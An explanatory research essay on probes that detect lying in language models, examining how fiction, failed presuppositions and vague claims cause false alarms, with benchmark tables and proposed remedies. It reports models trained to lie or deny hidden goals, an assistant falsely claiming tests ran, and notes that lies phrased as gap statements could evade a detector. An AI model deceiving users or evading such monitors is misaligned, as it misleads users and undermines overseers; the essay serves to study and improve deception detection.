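Most researchers who build these detectors define a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false. An honest mistake is therefore not a lie, and a model with a mistaken belief can lie by saying something true. In everyday use, lying usually also requires an intention to deceive. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues leave intention out in *Telling FIBS* (2026) to avoid philosophical disputes about what a model intends.

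A person can fail to believe a statement without believing that it is false. For example, someone may think that "The present king of France is bald" has no truth value. If lying requires believing the statement is false, that person would not be lying by asserting it, though doing so would hardly be honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly restrict their detectors to "knowing falsehoods", which a reply can contain only if it asserts statements that each have a truth value.

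Five speakers show where the definition becomes difficult:

- A novelist writes "Queen Anna ruled Denmark in 1850".
- An actor says on stage, "I poisoned the king".
- A car dealer says "The safety inspection found no faults", knowing that nobody inspected the car.
- An estate agent describes a flat as "close to the station" when the walk takes 15 minutes, a borderline case.
- A student pads an essay with a date and does not care whether it is right.

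The novelist and the actor assert nothing, so they are not lying. The dealer misled the buyer, but it is harder to say whether the dealer lied. On Strawson's view, the sentence about the inspection is neither true nor false, so the dealer did not lie. On Russell's view, the sentence can mean either that there was an inspection and it found no faults, which is false, or that no inspection found faults, which is true.

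The estate agent is not lying either. If borderline claims lack a truth value, the agent has no reason to believe this one is false. If Williamson is right and the claim is true or false, the agent cannot know which. The student's claim is true or false, but the student has no belief about which. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying because the speaker is indifferent to the truth.

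| Speaker | A lie? | What a binary probe could report | What a user would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | no | false, or true if the probe follows the story | no alarm, unless the model presents the story as fact |
| Actor | no | false, or true if the probe follows the character | no alarm, if the user asked for the role |
| Car dealer | depends on the theory | either | a warning that there was no inspection |
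| Estate agent | no | either, or a score near the middle | the walking time |
| Student | no | either | a warning that the date has no support |

Language models can do the equivalent of all five. For example, a coding assistant might report that its tests found no errors when it never ran any. Cooney raises a problem like the student's for models trained to say false things. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might sincerely believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex without representing it as false, and in neither case would it be lying.

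### Why benchmarks leave gaps out

The best-known test of these detectors is Liars' Bench, released in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models wrote. In some datasets, the model lies because a prompt tells it to, or to hide insider trading. In others, it gives wrong answers to hazardous questions or denies knowing the answers. Two use models that researchers trained to lie, such as one that knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. None of the datasets is about fiction or failed presuppositions.

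This is hard to avoid, given how researchers label lies. They first have to establish what the model believes, usually by checking what it says when it has no reason to lie. In one dataset described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if a prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave the wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. A statement without a truth value has no correct answer, so no reply about it can count as a lie. Cooney's tests have the same limitation, because they keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

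In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) added examples of two subtler kinds of deception, omission and exaggeration, which are probably the closest that these datasets come to misleading presuppositions and vague claims. They began with outright fabrications because the full truth behind an omission or exaggeration is often unavailable, so the labels would have been less reliable.

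Detectors also struggle with lies that do have a clear truth value. Moustafa and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and tested it on four of the benchmark's datasets. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing:

| The model lies about | General probe | Probe trained on the same dataset |
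|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The second probe also had the advantage of reading the model's response to a follow-up question about deception. Even so, the hidden states clearly contain information that the general probe does not use.

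The last row also shows how wording can mislead a detector. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of the 139 lies that Llama-3.3-70B told in this dataset were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using the model's hidden states. The researchers therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer" (78 lies and 112 honest replies). Most directions based on honest and deceptive characters did no better than random ones on these replies. A direction based on whether the model knew the answer worked on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. Researchers testing a probe on gaps should also hold the wording fixed.

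Larger datasets seem to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, many ending with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. They then tested the probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For five of these models, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90, even though the conversations alone did not reveal which denials were false. But the definition behind the training data excludes statements without a truth value, and the researchers' overview of the sources mentions neither fiction nor failed presuppositions. More data of this kind could therefore make probes better at detecting ordinary lies without making them better at handling statements that lack a truth value.

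Developers have also begun to look for dishonesty inside their own models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activations during training. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary, the company used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reviewed the transcripts in which they were most active. This method differs from an honesty probe, which researchers train on honest and dishonest outputs, but it could raise similar false alarms because a deception feature might well respond to a story about a con artist.

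### Fiction on the truthfulness spectrum

One set of truth data includes fiction. To test whether models have both general and narrow truth directions, Ying and colleagues wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional. They label as true, for example, the fictional statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. This labeling follows Lewis's view of fiction, so the data contain no truth-value gaps.

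Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others, which suggests that Llama-3.3-70B separates what is true in a story from what is false in it along some of the same directions it uses for facts. This is the best available evidence that models represent fiction in roughly the way Lewis described, but it is not conclusive. The AUROC for fiction compares fictional statements only with each other, so the true ones could all score lower than true statements about the real world.

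Ying and colleagues also looked for truth directions that work for only some kinds of statement. They trained a probe on all the kinds together, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process with new probes. After removing the directions shared by all the kinds and then those shared by smaller groups, they still found directions that worked for one kind and were nearly useless for the rest. Fiction thus appears to have its own truth directions as well as shared ones.

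A lie detector that relies on the shared directions could mistake fiction for lying. If a user asks for a new ending in which Frodo keeps the ring at home, the detector might flag that ending as a lie because it contradicts the original book. It might not flag a story that follows the book closely, although neither story asserts anything.

### A test with characters who deny the facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of lie detectors on pretence. It uses 8,916 replies that Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B gave while playing 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five characters are real types of people, such as a flat-earther, five come from fictional worlds, such as a British wizard, and five come from history, such as a medieval physician.

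The character's answer to each of the 1,486 yes-or-no questions contradicts the facts. Every model answered each question twice, once as "a helpful assistant" and once in character. For example, the assistant says the 1969 Moon landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist says the government faked it. The researchers count the in-character answer as a lie because it contradicts the model's "default belief", which is what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

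In this comparison, every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false answer follows a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both true and false answers after the character's prompt and tested the probes again.

They also built three tests in which truth is at odds with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and the model sees many earlier rounds with wrong answers. The false answer is now the more probable one.
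- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. To "What is 7+6?", the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The study evaluated eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The probes differ mainly in their training data. These are the results for Llama, where 1 means that every true answer scores above every false one and 0 means the reverse:

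| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
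| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Answers to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

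Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column, but some fall below chance under a shared prompt, including Cooney's probe, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, Cooney's probe scored 0.991, so the drop is not just a reaction to text that the model would not have written in that context.

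On Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three extra tests. Compliance was the hardest test. Only the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" scored above chance on it, and that probe scored zero on persona belief. Results on other models fit this pattern less well. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared character prompt, so something other than these three factors must also cause errors.

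### How the new probe avoids these errors

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression trained on simple factual statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, some of them negated. In some training examples, the honest answer disobeys the prompt. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labeled honest and "No" deceptive, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting obedience or the more probable answer.

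Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the extra tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove these errors. The result under the shared character prompt is more impressive, since the training data contain no such characters. The new probe's average score was at least 0.90 on all three models, with both separate and shared prompts.

Part of the improvement came simply from reading a marker at the end of the reply instead of the statement's last word. Under the shared prompt, this change raised the score of the oldest type of probe, trained on plain statements, from 0.607 to 0.898. Adding the examples about obedience, along with the chat format, raised the score to 0.975 and fixed the compliance errors.

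The new probe performed worst on the fictional characters. Under the shared prompt, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 for the British wizard. The researchers suggest that models have read so much about these fictional worlds that they represent fictional facts together with real ones. This explanation fits the shared truth directions that Ying and colleagues found.

Truth-value gaps might also contribute. One of the questions for the wizard is "Is a winged horse a living animal?" Winged horses don't exist, so on some views the answer "no" is true, while on others the question has no correct yes-or-no answer. The study does not compare such questions with plainly factual ones. Researchers could use its method to do so, but they would need questions labelled as lacking a truth value.

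### Should role-played falsehoods count as lies?

Von Klinski and colleagues choose to count everything that contradicts the assistant's default belief as a lie, for safety reasons. False medical advice can harm a user even when the model is playing a medieval physician. In a deployed product, the company often writes the prompt that sets up the character, and the user may never see it. The rule also gives researchers a standard they can check by asking the assistant the same question five times.

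A detector that followed the character's beliefs could miss important falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer paying business customers towards a particular cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials when the prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2% of denials of the same goal when it described a free customer, for whom the model behaved normally. The researchers suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona may believe that it has no such goal. If so, an auditor who talked to that persona would learn little about the one that business customers meet.

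On the other hand, an actor does not lie, and a user who asks for a flat-earther's monologue knows what to expect. Cooney points out that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt a character's belief, so that stating it would not be a lie. A model seems fairly unlikely to adopt the beliefs of characters created only by a prompt, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that these characters' false beliefs still scored well below true statements. But a model that does not adopt the belief may just be acting, which is not lying either.

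Ying and colleagues labelled similar cases the opposite way. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and counted its true statements as lies because the user would expect falsehoods. Their probes for ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on this dataset, close to guessing, so the probes' scores matched neither way of labelling. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well, probably because it learned from the labels what counted as a lie in each setting. High accuracy therefore does not show that a detector uses the right definition of lying.

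The argument for the safety rule is strongest when the user has not asked for a performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 takes a similar view of system-prompt instructions. It describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because the model more often agrees to assert claims it knows are false when it thinks they will do little harm. If the user requested a story or a role, the same rule would mainly produce false alarms. It would be clearer to call these detectors "default-belief detectors" and to decide separately whether a contradiction deserves a warning.

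### How gaps can multiply false alarms

Even a modest number of statements without a truth value could make a good detector hard to use. Here is an example with invented numbers. A model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are lies, 7,900 are ordinary honest statements and 2,000 are gap statements, such as lines from stories. The detector catches 90 of the lies and raises false alarms on 1% of the ordinary statements. The last two columns show what happens if it flags 30% or 1% of the gap statements:

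| Kind of output | Number | Alarms if it flags 30% of gaps | Alarms if it flags 1% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Ordinary statements | 7,900 | 79 | 79 |
| Gap statements | 2,000 | 600 | 20 |
| All outputs | 10,000 | 769 | 189 |
| Share of alarms that are lies | | 12% | 48% |

About one in every eight or nine alarms is a lie in the first case, compared with nearly one in two in the second. Catching more lies would hardly help. If the detector caught all 100 but still flagged 30% of the gap statements, only 13% of its alarms would be lies.

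The developer might not anticipate the problem. Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, but this figure doesn't measure how the detector behaves on gaps. The detector in the first case would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1% but would flag almost 7% of all honest outputs.

Real detectors also tend to catch fewer lies than this one. Cooney found that an earlier study had set its threshold incorrectly, and correcting it lowered the catch rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73.2%. Al Zami and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset, and their best catch rate was 47%. At that rate, with false alarms on 30% of gaps, only 6% of the alarms would be for lies.

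The share of flagged statements that are lies also depends heavily on how common gaps are. If there were 200 gap statements instead of 2,000, and 9,700 ordinary ones, 36% of the statements flagged by the first detector would be lies. So a detector that works well for a coding assistant could be almost useless in a storytelling app.

A detector that ignored gap statements altogether would miss those meant to mislead, like the car dealer's remark. If 40 of the 2,000 are deliberately misleading, a detector that flags 30% of gap statements would catch about 12 of them by luck, while one that flags 1% would probably catch none. A detector should identify why a statement is unusual instead of just leaving it unflagged.

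### Adding a third class or letting the detector abstain

The most direct remedy is to train the detector on a third class, "neither". It could then set gap statements aside before looking for lies. Suppose that in the example it sets aside 90% of the gap statements, but also 10% of the ordinary statements and 10% of the lies:

| Kind of output | Set aside | Remaining | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
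| Lies | 10 | 90 | 81 |
| Ordinary statements | 790 | 7,110 | 71 |
| Gap statements | 1,800 | 200 | 60 |
| All outputs | 2,600 | 7,400 | 212 |

Of the flagged outputs, 38% are now lies, up from 12%, but the detector catches nine fewer lies and someone has to decide how to handle 2,600 outputs. If nobody reviews those outputs, a model could avoid detection by phrasing its lies to resemble statements that lack a truth value.

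The third class also needs training examples of more than one kind of gap. The probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained on invented names recognised such names very well, but they would probably not respond to the car dealer, who uses only familiar words. Training the third class on one kind of gap may leave the false-alarm rate for the others unchanged.

A detector can abstain when its score is too close to the threshold, or when conformal prediction leaves more than one plausible label. This takes little effort and needs no examples of statements that lack a truth value, but it helps only if such statements score near the threshold. In the same study, statements with invented names often scored far from it. Abstention also treats all uncertain cases alike, though a user would probably want to know whether the detector abstained because of an obscure fact, a vague word or a missing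 inspection.

### Separate scores for support and denial

A detector could instead measure separately how strongly a model supports a statement and how strongly it denies it. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, tested a version of this that uses a model's answers instead of its hidden states. One prompt asks the model whether it can verify a claim, and another asks whether it can refute it. There are four possible results:

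| Can verify it? | Can refute it? | Interpretation | Share of results on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | 23% |
| no | yes | false | 36% |
| yes | yes | the model contradicts itself | 31% |
| no | no | the model has no verdict | 11% |

The last column gives the average for three large, now outdated models on 400 right and wrong answers to short factual questions. The method accepts only the first two results and abstains otherwise.

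On the same questions, the two-score method raised the F1 score from 0.66 to 0.74 compared with asking whether the answer was true. But it gave a verdict on only 58% of them, and the score ignores the rest, so some of the improvement may come from skipping difficult questions. A fairer comparison would let the simpler method skip its least certain 42%. The two-score method also used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long.

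Scoring verification and refutation separately has a clear advantage over using a single probability to detect gaps, or statements without a truth value. A probability of 0.5 can mean that a model has evidence on both sides or on neither, and two scores distinguish these cases. But they do not distinguish gaps from ignorance. A model can neither verify nor refute the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, which has an unknown truth value, or a borderline claim about baldness, which may have none. The results also depend on the model. In one comparison, Claude models could neither verify nor refute 30% of the claims, while this almost never happened with GPT models. Every claim had a truth value, so a model's failure to verify or refute a claim does not by itself show a gap.

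The word "refute" in the second question is also ambiguous. It could mean showing that a statement is false or only that it is not true, and these differ for statements that lack a truth value. A developer would have to specify the intended meaning in the prompt and check that the model follows it.

### Checking presuppositions first

Another approach avoids the question of truth-value gaps by testing the presupposition as a separate statement. "The safety inspection found no faults" presupposes that there was an inspection. If there wasn't one, "There was a safety inspection" is false, and an ordinary binary probe can handle it. If the model represents this statement as false, the detector can warn the user about the missing inspection, regardless of whether Strawson or Russell is right about the original sentence. Similarly, for a vague claim such as "close to the station", a detector could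 prompt for the walking time.

This would catch the deception that the definition of lying leaves out, but the detector would have to find the presuppositions in every sentence. The small models that Azin and colleagues tested often failed to detect when a sentence no longer had a presupposition. The detector could also flag sound statements. In Wagner's experiment, the model challenged 14% of sound questions even when a probe decided which ones it should check. At that rate, the detector would wrongly correct about 1,100 of the 7,900 ordinary statements in the example.

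A lie detector that checks presuppositions needs to treat fiction separately. Almost every sentence in a novel presupposes that its characters exist, so the detector would flag most of the book unless it first recognised the text as a story. When a user has asked for a story, the user's instructions are probably better evidence of this than a truth probe's output.

### Labels that record the kind of gap

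All of these remedies would be easier to evaluate if datasets recorded why a statement might lack a truth value. A single "neither" label hides the difference between an unknown fact, a failed presupposition and a line from a novel. A more useful set of labels would also record what the speaker was doing and which verdicts philosophers would accept:

| Statement | Kind | Asserted? | Possible verdicts | Warning needed? |
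|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safety inspection found no faults (there was none) | failed presupposition | yes | neither, false or true | yes |
| Queen Anna ruled Denmark in 1850 (in a novel) | fiction | no | neither, false, or true in the story | no |
| The flat is close to the station (15 minutes away) | vague | yes | neither, or true or false but unknowable | give the time |
| There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way | unknown fact | yes | true or false | say that nobody knows |

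If statements were labeled by kind, researchers could measure a detector's false alarms on each kind without first settling whether the statements really lack a truth value. They could also test existing probes without any new training.

Writing and checking the examples would take the most effort. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 statements of one kind, researchers can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on similar statements is below 1%. Covering six kinds (failed presuppositions, fiction, vague claims, partly true plurals, category errors and self-reference) would therefore take at least 1,800 statements, plus true and false controls that use the same words. That is far fewer than the 163,016 conversations Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled, but people with some training in philosophy or linguistics would have to check the labels, and they would often disagree.
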